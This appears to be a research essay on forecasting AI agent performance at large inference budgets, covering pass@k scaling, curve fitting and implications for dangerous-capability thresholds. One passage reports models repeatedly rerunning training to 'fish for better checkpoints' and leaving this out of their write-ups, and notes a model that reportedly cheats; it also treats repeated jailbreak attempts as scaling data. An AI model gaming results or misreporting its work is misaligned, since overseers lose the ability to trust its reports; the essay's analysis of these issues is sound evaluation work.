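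Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, first documented the pattern at scale, using models that are now old and up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues modelled the share of problems solved within k attempts as exp(−A/k^B), with A and B fitted to the data. When the share is close to 1, the failure rate is about A/k^B. The formula fitted most of their curves well, but it was clearly off for one model writing formal proofs.

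Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where the power law comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They examined 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly tried to get past models' safeguards. The failure rate on each one fell exponentially with more attempts, and only the average across problems or requests followed a power law. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when the density of success rates near zero is itself a power law. This also explains why attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would allow, because every request eventually got through and there was no tail of very hard ones.

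### What zero successes leave open

A forecast for many attempts therefore depends on the hardest tasks, and a few attempts give the least information about those tasks. If an agent fails a task five times out of five, the result rules out only success rates above about 45% at 95% confidence. This limit is the success rate p that solves (1 − p)^5 = 0.05. When the number of failures n is larger, the limit is about 3/n.

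An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail five attempts in a row about 95% of the time. With 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with five attempts would therefore nearly always miss that the agent can solve the task with a larger budget.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a score of zero on the first attempt can be followed by very different results after more attempts. They gave small reasoning models sets of 50 multiplication problems in base 7. On four-digit numbers, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none on the first attempt but 26% within 32 attempts. On numbers with seven or more digits, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none even after 32 attempts.

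The Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so their success rate on any one problem is probably below about 0.03%. That is low enough for most purposes, but someone who can make a million attempts and check them automatically might still succeed.

### Better estimators and their limits

The older way to forecast pass@k was to plot the measured values on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope at small k may also differ from the slope at large k. The extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

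Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. This treats a task with no successes as evidence of a low success rate rather than proof of a zero rate. Their method also gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes, because more data on easy tasks adds little to forecasts for large numbers of attempts. They tested it on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using 10,000 real attempts per problem to check forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts. Its forecasts were closer to the true values than those of the two older methods across the models and datasets.

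The method still assumes that a Beta distribution describes the tasks, and a test with few attempts cannot confirm this. In a small version of a construction by Singh and Singh, an evaluator makes three attempts per task and finds that tasks with zero, one, two and three successes are equally common. This result fits an even spread of success rates, but it also fits a benchmark on which half the tasks have a 21.1% success rate and the other half 78.9%. The predicted failure rate after 100 attempts is 1% for the even spread and about 2 in 100 billion for the two-level benchmark. The evaluator could tell which is right by making more attempts per task, but not by adding more tasks.

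Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate how closely an evaluator could predict the failure rate after 1,000 attempts from 16 attempts per task on an unlimited number of tasks. The highest failure rate consistent with those results was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst.

One of the four cases shows how a Beta forecast can go wrong. On 127 school mathematics problems, a Llama model succeeded in only 0.13% of attempts at one problem and in more than 20% of attempts at each of the others. A smooth distribution gives little probability to a lone outlier like this. Under one way of estimating the true success rates, the Beta forecast put the remaining failure rate at least 85 times too low. The true failure rate was only about 0.2%, so the error would hardly change a benchmark score, but it would matter to someone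 who wants to know whether any task is still out of reach.

Singh and Singh also offer a cruder bound that assumes nothing about the distribution and uses only the share of tasks with zero successes. For example, if an agent fails all 16 attempts on 20 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% interval for the true share of such tasks is 13% to 29%. The share still unsolved after 32 attempts must then lie between 1.6% and 29%, and after 1,000 attempts between practically zero and 29%. The upper end applies if the unsolved tasks are impossible, and the lower end if all the tasks are equally hard and the failures were due to chance.

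### When a long run builds on its earlier work

These methods all assume fresh attempts with a constant chance of success, so they don't apply to agents that use feedback or continue from where they stopped. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested whether short runs can predict long ones in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* They gave four models 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems and divided each run into blocks of 200,000 output tokens. The longest runs had eight blocks, or 1.6 million tokens, in which the model repeatedly criticized and revised its proof.

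The simplest forecast treats every block as a fresh chance and applies the pass@k formula to the success rate of one-block runs. Hasan and colleagues' alternative separates finding a workable strategy from carrying it out. Let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block, and ε(m) the chance of completing the proof within m blocks, counting the block in which the model found the strategy. The chance of success within K blocks is then

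s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) × ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a strategy in each block. Once it finds one, it has a 25% chance of finishing the proof in the same block and otherwise finishes in the next. Only 5% of its one-block runs succeed, so the simple forecast for eight blocks is 34%. The true figure is 80%, because most proofs take a second block after the model finds a strategy.

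To estimate ε, Hasan and colleagues ran each model with a correct strategy of at most 25 words in its prompt. They combined these results with those of one-block runs to forecast how many of 171 long runs would have succeeded by the end of each block. For Claude Opus 4.8, the typical error fell from 7.2 runs with the simple forecast to 2.9 with a stabilized version of the two-part forecast. For GPT-5.5, the simple forecast had a slightly lower error, 2.4 runs compared with 3.7. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block once it had the strategy, so the second part of the forecast had little to account for.

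Short runs alone can therefore predict long ones for some models but not others, and an evaluator cannot tell from the short runs' success rate which kind of model they have. In this experiment, the short runs and the runs with hints were together allowed 48 blocks per problem, twice as many as the three long runs they were meant to predict. Forecasting this way also required a correct strategy for every problem, which an evaluator will not have for a problem that nobody has solved.

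### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

For day-long tasks, *EdgeBench* uses the log-sigmoid formula to forecast the average score directly. The ByteDance team derives the formula from a theory that treats a task as a network of many small pieces of score. Each piece the agent earns may make some of the others easier to earn. For example, a program that runs makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma can shorten later proofs.

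If earned pieces make missing ones easier to earn about equally throughout the network, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the fraction of pieces earned. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to earn.

The theory measures this progress against the logarithm of time. It assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of connections the agent has to search, while the agent searches at a steady rate. Each further step then takes several times as long as the one before, so the difficulty that the agent can handle grows with log t. Together, these assumptions give

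dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and integrating gives

log[x/(1 − x)] = β log(t/t_mid),

where t_mid is the time at which x reaches one half. Solving for x gives x = 1/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β), and multiplying by the score ceiling S_max gives the log-sigmoid.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for real tasks. A proof that depends on one decisive lemma has a bottleneck, so the pieces earned do not all help equally. The gravitational-wave run described earlier jumped by seven points at a time, so its pieces were not small. Averaging over tasks smooths out such jumps, but the average is a log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and similar values of β. That seems unlikely for tasks that would take experts 57 hours on average and up to 320. If the midpoints vary widely, the average could still be S-shaped, but β would partly measure how much the tasks differ,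 not just how fast the agent learns. The ceiling must also stay fixed, and it does not if longer runs open up new approaches.

The ByteDance team did not observe these networks in any task. It presents the derivation as one mechanism that would be enough to produce the curve.

### EdgeBench's forecast for hours 6.5 to 12

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average curve and extended it to 12 hours. For all five models, the typical error over the later hours was below one point on the 100-point scale. The forecast was least accurate for GPT-5.4, perhaps because of its service outages.

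The forecast is accurate, but the five averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A much simpler method also works well: a straight line through each model's scores at hours 4 and 6, with time on a logarithmic scale, misses the five actual scores at hour 12 by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The forecast therefore shows that average progress was smooth over less than one doubling of time, but gives little reason to prefer the log-sigmoid to other smooth curves.

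*EdgeBench* also reports close log-sigmoid fits to 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. These fits used each entire curve, so they are not forecasts. Fitting the first 12 hours of the 72-hour runs and predicting the rest would be a much harder test.

### Curves that agree until the data end

The four S-shaped formulas that the team compared fit the full curves almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.390 to 0.404 points, against 0.717 for a straight line in log time. Formulas that fit the data this similarly can still give very different predictions beyond the range of the data.

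For example, the earlier log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of 2 hours and a β of 0.8. A Weibull curve with a ceiling of 52.2 points can stay within 0.3 points of it from hour 1 to hour 12. The table shows both curves after hour 12.

| Time | Log-sigmoid | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 4 hours | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| 12 hours | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| 72 hours | 56.8 | 52.2 |
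| Ceiling | 60.0 | 52.2 |

By 72 hours, the Weibull curve has almost stopped rising, while the log-sigmoid is still more than three points below its ceiling. The log-sigmoid's gap to its ceiling shrinks as a power of time, as the failure rate does in a benchmark with a tail of very hard tasks. The Weibull curve's gap shrinks much faster, exponentially in a power of time. In real runs, noise of half a point would easily hide the difference between the curves during the first 12 hours.

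The team cites the advantage of continuous runs over fresh starts as support for the log-sigmoid. That result is evidence against pure repetition, but it does not show how quickly gains fade after the first day. Someone who needs a 72-hour forecast should report the predictions of several of these curves and treat their spread as the minimum uncertainty.

### Forecasts for a single task

A company deciding whether to extend one agent's run needs a forecast for that task, not an average over 134 tasks. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts using *EdgeBench*'s published scores for 252 task-model pairs. They predicted the rest of each run from its scores at hours 2 and 4 and the typical shape of curves on other tasks in the same category.

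They compared the log-sigmoid with a *retry curve*, S_max(1 − r^t), which describes repeated attempts that get no better with experience. Here r is a fitted number between 0 and 1. The errors in the table are percentages of the actual score.

| Hour | Median error, retry curve | Median error, log-sigmoid | Within 20%, retry curve | Within 20%, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 87% | 81% |
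| 8 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 78% | 73% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 8.8% | 69% | 66% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 10.9% | 65% | 62% |

The median error nearly triples between hours 6 and 12, and by hour 12 more than a third of the forecasts are off by over 20%. For a score of 50, the typical error would be about 5 points, but a substantial minority of forecasts would miss by more than 10.

Liu and colleagues do not compare these errors with those of the simplest forecast, that scores do not change after hour 4. That forecast would be 11% to 19% too low at hour 12 for the average scores on all 134 tasks. Its median error might be much smaller on single tasks, where runs often stall for hours, so it is hard to tell how much the fitted curves improve on it.

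The retry curve did about as well as the log-sigmoid, even though *EdgeBench* found in its own experiment that experience helped. A curve can therefore predict scores reasonably well even when it rests on a wrong assumption about what produces them.

Single runs are hard to predict because their largest gains often come from one discovery. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5's scores from the first four hours gave no sign of the seven-point jump that followed.

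### Beyond the compute used in training

A forecast may also fail because the model's training did not prepare it to use such large budgets. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, Tillman (2026) calls the ability to keep improving at these budgets *compute extrapolation*.

Developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes. Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task for which 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The definition ignores the top 1% because a model would learn little from one exceptionally long task. A model shows compute extrapolation if it continues to improve when given more than N for a task.

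Tillman describes the extent of this with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The *slope* compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend predicted. If f is the curve fitted below N, the slope at a larger budget C is the number s for which

actual score = f(N) + s × [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 40 at that budget, and the earlier trend predicts 50 at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 45, the slope is 0.5, because it gained half of the predicted 10 points. If it still scores 40, the slope is zero. If the score stops rising at two million tokens, the ceiling is 20, because two million is 20 times N.

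Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had a slope of about zero, and that labs began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings to be easier to reach in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect small steps forward, than in work where progress is hard to judge.

An evaluator whose runs all use budgets below N has no evidence about the slope beyond N, so extending the fitted curve means assuming a slope of 1. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake, seeing o1 stop improving, expecting its successors to stop at a similar budget, and badly underestimating them.

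AISI found that scores on its short cyber exercises were still rising at 50 million tokens. This could be compute extrapolation, where models keep improving beyond the run lengths they were trained on, or the developers may have trained the models on runs that long. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 500 million tokens. Outsiders usually can't check which is right, because developers do not publish how much compute they used per training task.

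Evaluators can identify some possible breaks in the trend from the software used to run the model. In the AISI study, the software began summarizing a run's history once it passed 130,000 tokens. Shorter runs don't show how well the model works from such summaries, so an evaluator should include some runs that go well past that point.

### How to test a forecast

The basic test is to predict results that were not used in the fit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), which covers the similar problem of predicting training results, recommends leaving some scales out of the fit and repeating runs with different random seeds. It also shows that uncertainty in the slope makes a forecast less certain in proportion to its logarithmic distance from the data. *EdgeBench*'s forecast from 6.5 to 12 hours covered 0.9 doublings. Success over that distance is weak evidence for a forecast from 12 to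 72 hours, which would cover 2.6 doublings, or from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, which would cover 4.3.

The held-back results should come from the largest budgets. Removing random points from the middle of a best-so-far curve makes the test easy, because the points on either side nearly determine the missing values. If the forecast is for new tasks or new models, the forecaster should also hold back whole tasks or models.

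The forecaster should also choose the formula and write down a predicted range before seeing the large-budget results, then compare the forecast's errors with those of simple rules such as "no change" and a straight line in log time. A 90% range should contain the result about nine times in ten, but checking this takes many forecasts. *EdgeBench* tests five models on the same tasks, which provides less evidence than five independent tests because an unusual set of tasks would affect all five results. For repeated attempts, Singh and Singh recommend reporting three things separately: the values measured directly, the full range consistent with the data, and the forecast that depends on a chosen formula.

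An evaluator can also run a sample of the tasks at the full budget. If an agent fails 300 tasks at a small budget, the evaluator can pick 30 of them at random and run each once at the full budget. If none succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that full-budget runs would solve fewer than about 10% of the 300. If three succeed, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 27%. That interval is wide, but the method requires no assumption about how success changes with budget, and it uses a tenth as many full-budget runs as testing all 300 tasks.

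## Do single-attempt tests understate what long-running deployments achieve?

The argument that they do has four premises.

1. A deployment allows many attempts, or one attempt far longer than the test allowed.
2. The chance of success rises with the extra attempts or time.
3. A person or program can recognize a success.
4. The failures along the way are affordable.

If all four conditions hold, a system that failed the test may well succeed in use. They usually hold for someone trying to break into a computer network, but not for the shopkeeper with no test programs, who can't tell a good repair of the login page from one that lets strangers into customers' accounts.

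Each premise holds in only some deployments, so whether the claim is true of a model depends on how the model is used. The right measure depends on which premise fails.

| What is different about the deployment | What to measure |
|---|---|
| It allows only one attempt | First-try success, at the budget the user will really pay for |
| Extra attempts don't help | The single-attempt score, which is already about right |
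| Nobody can recognize a success | How often the answer that the user would end up with is right |
| Failures do damage | The value of the successes minus the cost of the failures |
| Every job must succeed | pass^k |

### A billion tokens on one program

Whether a deployment can do more than a test allowed depends mostly on its budget. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark to see what happens without such a tight cap. The agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original on any input and read the documentation and some example tests, but it can't see the source code or use the internet.

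Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A test capped at $10 would have stopped this run at 4% of its final cost and recorded a failure. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. AISI cites a run of up to a billion tokens that made progress earlier models could not. Even budgets like these may be too small. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reproduces preliminary results from Epoch AI in which models were still making progress on the harder programs when they hit the token limit. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

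A few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is little compared with weeks of an engineer's wages, so the first premise clearly holds here. AISI adds that it will hold for more tasks as the price per token falls. But Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in one long attempt, so MirrorCode is evidence that small budgets understate what models can do, and weaker evidence about the effect of the number of attempts.

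Success is also much easier to recognize on MirrorCode than in most software projects, because few clients who commission software already have a working copy of it. On MirrorCode, the original program defines the correct output for every input, and the agent can check its work against the visible tests any number of times. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the third or so that Epoch AI hides from the agent. Scoring takes place on a separate system that does not contain the original program. Epoch AI also told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and the agent failed.

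Under the strict rule, even gotree remains unsolved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The models had also probably seen these open-source programs' code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains the results, since the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

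The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems.

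OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. They worked in groups and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that solutions never break down, and others that they can. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The winning group, with about 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens.

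All four premises hold in this case. OpenAI could pay for the attempts, which it said cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits an estimate by the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. The groups that failed wasted money but did no other harm.

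Mathematicians could trust the result within days because a computer had checked the proof. Experts can take months to refute a wrong proof of a famous problem, and these agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem alone. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People then only had to confirm that the formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof, matched the prize problem. According to Scientific American, the Lean check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. The translation came after the agents had their proof, so it doesn't explain how they told good ideas from bad ones during the search.

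The result is weaker evidence about the value of attempts alone, because the agents shared their work and staff steered them. Outside information may also have helped. OpenAI began after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, and a rumor like that can help people choose which problems to attempt. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge had used a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Its account also includes no single-agent run for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the other 9,999 agents added.

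### From 4,000 problems to 372

OpenAI's next large release, 722 papers by an internal model posted in October 2026, relied far less on teams of agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each covering one problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

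*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

The 372 successes establish the model's reach, because one correct proof is enough to show that it can sometimes solve an open problem. Estimating how often it will succeed also requires the number of problems it tried. The model produced a result on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and a complete solution on about 6%, so it will probably fail on a new problem of the same kind.

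Even a known success rate applies only to problems like those in the sample. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. A lower rate on later problems need not mean the model got worse, since those problems may have been harder. OpenAI described its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* as "a selection of ten results", which could have come from 12 problems or from 1,000. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported attempts at all ten problems in a set written by outside mathematicians. Ten problems give only a rough success rate, but OpenAI could not improve it by choosing which ones to report.

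The Navier–Stokes work also involved selection. OpenAI started on every open Millennium problem, then moved agents away from the others once Navier–Stokes looked most promising. The failures on those other problems therefore don't show whether the agents could have solved them with a larger budget.

### One prompt can use a lot of compute

A result from one prompt can take a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The usual budget for a question in Humanity's Last Exam is 64,000 tokens, so by that estimate the average result used 16 to 300 times as much.

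With that many tokens, a model can try an approach, find the mistake and switch to another before it writes its answer. A mathematician would call these separate attempts, but a test that counts final answers would record only one. The number of prompts measures how much a person had to do and gives almost no information about how much searching the model did.

The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If the model spent as long on the problems it failed, it worked for about 32 hours per published result and 51 hours per complete solution. The true figures could be higher, because a model may stop as soon as it has a proof but keep working on a problem it can't solve.

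Even 20 million tokens is small compared with the Navier–Stokes run, which used at least 6,500 times as many. The October release shows that one agent with one prompt can solve many open problems if it has a large token budget. For problems like these, a single-attempt test with a large budget would have revealed much of what the model could do, but one with a small budget would have missed it.

### Thousands of dollars and little progress

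Models achieved much less with a large computing budget when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. Their results were measured against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

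On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the existing one. But it made training much slower. After adjusting for time and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The experiments cost thousands of dollars.

The second and third premises both failed here. Extra experiments did not bring either model close to the human result, and the rising scores overstated their progress. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance alone varies the score of a training run by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the true level on average, even if the method is useless. Fable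 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

A person therefore had to check every claimed improvement, which removed much of the benefit of letting the agents work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol has a wider problem of this kind. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, that the model sometimes cheats.

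GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorized the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

This is one task with one human method for comparison, so it can't show that large budgets are useless for research. The comparison is also demanding, because published methods are selected for success, and many human researchers with the same computing time would presumably have found nothing as good. Still, the results in mathematics gave little reason to expect that thousands of dollars would achieve so little here. One likely reason is that a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while a new training method has to be tested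 on real training runs, which are slow, expensive and noisy.

Repetition can also fail to help when each attempt needs few resources. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models which repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, showed little sign of learning from experience. The agents tried few of the possible kinds of card deck. Depending on the model, the kind it used most made up between half and all of its exploratory games. The agents still struggled when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice on strategy. Claude Opus 5, however, improved with experience on the text games that Li and colleagues wrote, so the second premise needs testing for each model and each kind of task.

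### When repeated attempts overstate usefulness

Pass@k gives full credit for a success however many failures came before it. Suppose that an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, that a success is worth V dollars, and that each failure does L dollars of damage. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, and (1 − p)/p of them fail. The expected net gain is therefore

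V − c/p − L(1 − p)/p.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p) and costs $5 (c), an agent that retries until it succeeds makes ten attempts on average. If success is worth $1,000 (V) and failures do no damage, the average net gain is $950. The gain falls to $50 if each failure does $100 of damage, and becomes a loss of $850 if each does $200. Pass@k is the same in all three cases because it doesn't measure the damage from failures.

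Some failures also rule out any later success. An agent might delete the only copy of a database, lock itself out of an account or send a client the wrong contract. Let s be the chance that an attempt ends the job in this way. The chance of success within k attempts is then

p/(p + s) × [1 − (1 − p − s)^k].

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of irreversible failure (s), the agent succeeds within 20 attempts 64% of the time, although its pass@20 is 88%. Unlimited attempts would raise the 64% only to 67%, because in the remaining third of cases the agent causes the irreversible failure first. An evaluator who resets the task after every attempt will not detect this limit.

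Tax work shows how much the value of repeated attempts depends on being able to check the results. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, includes 50 professional tax assignments. Agents have to search through client records and spot issues the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, meaning they met at least 95% of the grading criteria. If it had the same chance on every assignment, 20 independent attempts would include at least one pass about 90% of the time. But the client would then have 20 tax returns, about 18 of them inadequate, and would need an accountant to find a good one. The accountant might do better to prepare the return from scratch. For a client without an accountant, 10.8% is a much better estimate of the model's usefulness than 90%.

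Other deployments, such as handling refunds, need every job to succeed, so pass@k overstates their value too. A long deployment can even do worse than a single-attempt test suggests if each job builds on the last. Shen and colleagues measured such a decline over successive rounds of coding requests.

### Testing in the open world

Most evidence that scores rise with more attempts comes from automatically graded benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Such benchmarks therefore overrepresent work for which the third premise holds.

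In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues argued for *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts a long, messy real-world task and people study what it did. These tasks include obstacles that benchmark designers usually remove, such as forms, account checks and vague instructions. People can read the records to tell whether a run failed because the model lacked an ability or because it got stuck on something trivial. They can also notice damage that an automatic score would miss.

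CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, has used an agent to build an app and get it into Apple's App Store, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). This was a real test because Apple had to accept the app, although acceptance doesn't show that anyone would want to use it. In a later CRUX project, agents wrote research papers on questions that human researchers had already worked on, and those researchers graded the papers and rejected them. The CRUX team recorded its predictions before the runs, which is useful because almost any outcome of a single long run can seem obvious afterwards.

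The main weakness of these evaluations is the small number of runs. If an agent succeeds in its only run, the 95% interval for its success rate goes from 2.5% to 100%. It may be impossible to repeat the run under the same conditions, since websites change and an account that already exists can't be opened again. This also makes it hard to compare models tested at different times. When people step in to help the agent or prevent harm, it becomes harder to tell what the agent did on its own. Readers can also learn little about reliability from a striking success unless the team reports how many projects it tried.

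As a compromise, Epoch AI collected tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say these tasks take more work to evaluate than most benchmarks, and every further attempt would need grading too.

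## How should safety decisions account for inference budgets?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, or too dangerous to release. Developers usually set a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and test whether the model reaches it. But users may later spend far more on a task than the testers did. A model that stayed below the threshold in testing can therefore cross it afterwards, without any change to its weights.

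### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more on hacking exercises. For the leading models, AISI estimated this horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The developer would release such a model without the safeguards if it tested only with the smaller budget, even though a test with the larger budget would require them.

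If the horizon grows along a straight line on logarithmic scales between those two points, then at a budget of B tokens it is about

2 × (B / 2.5 million)^0.65 hours.

The model reaches the eight-hour threshold at about 21 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, that costs $42 per task, compared with $5 for the small test and $100 for the large one. Almost anyone who wanted to break into a network could afford the extra $95 for the large test's budget, so the small test gives the wrong answer even if the developer worries only about ordinary criminals.

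The 80% requirement can mislead too, because an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying and needs only one success.

### Brown's case for curves and projections

In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls current safety evaluations "broken". He says testers typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. He proposes plotting scores against compute or time and projecting safety test results to larger budgets. The abstract of his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also calls for companies to revise their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

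To follow this advice, a developer would run the same dangerous-capability test at several budgets, publish the whole curve, and extend it to the amount a serious attacker might spend. The last step is by far the hardest, because $10 million is 100,000 times $100, while the two budgets in the example above differ by a factor of only about 20. Extending the line between them to $10 million gives a horizon of about 25,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. If the model stops improving at $100, the horizon stays at 14 hours. I would not trust either figure, and a developer who published only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

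Brown also values expensive tests as an early warning, because an ability that costs $1 million to obtain today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year, though the estimate varies enormously with the method. At that rate, a $1 million ability would cost about $14,000 after one year and $190 after two. Either way, developers would have some time to prepare. But much of the saving comes from newer, cheaper models, so the warning may apply more to a future release than to the model under test.

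Spending more money can't shorten a test of a very long run. Brown notes that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while today's scaffolds keep agents working for days or weeks. If an agent can work for a month, the only way to know for sure what it will do by the end is to run it for a month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about two months, so a three-month test of GPT-6 Astra that began at its release would have ended after its successor was already in use. A developer that hosts its own model could release it with a cap on run length and raise the cap as longer tests finish, but it couldn't enforce a cap on a model whose weights anyone can download.

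Even a short run can use much more compute than the one the testers examined. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, is a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that uses much more compute on each question. A safety test of Gemini 3 at its ordinary setting could miss what the model can do in that mode, so the safety report needs to name the setting as well as the model.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports reach and reliability at each. It is also working to define *minimum informative budgets*. The aim is to check whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute, because a failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only after that point.

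This budget will differ between models and kinds of task, so a regulator can't set one number and keep it for years. A plateau can also be temporary, so the rule lowers the risk of stopping too early but doesn't remove it.

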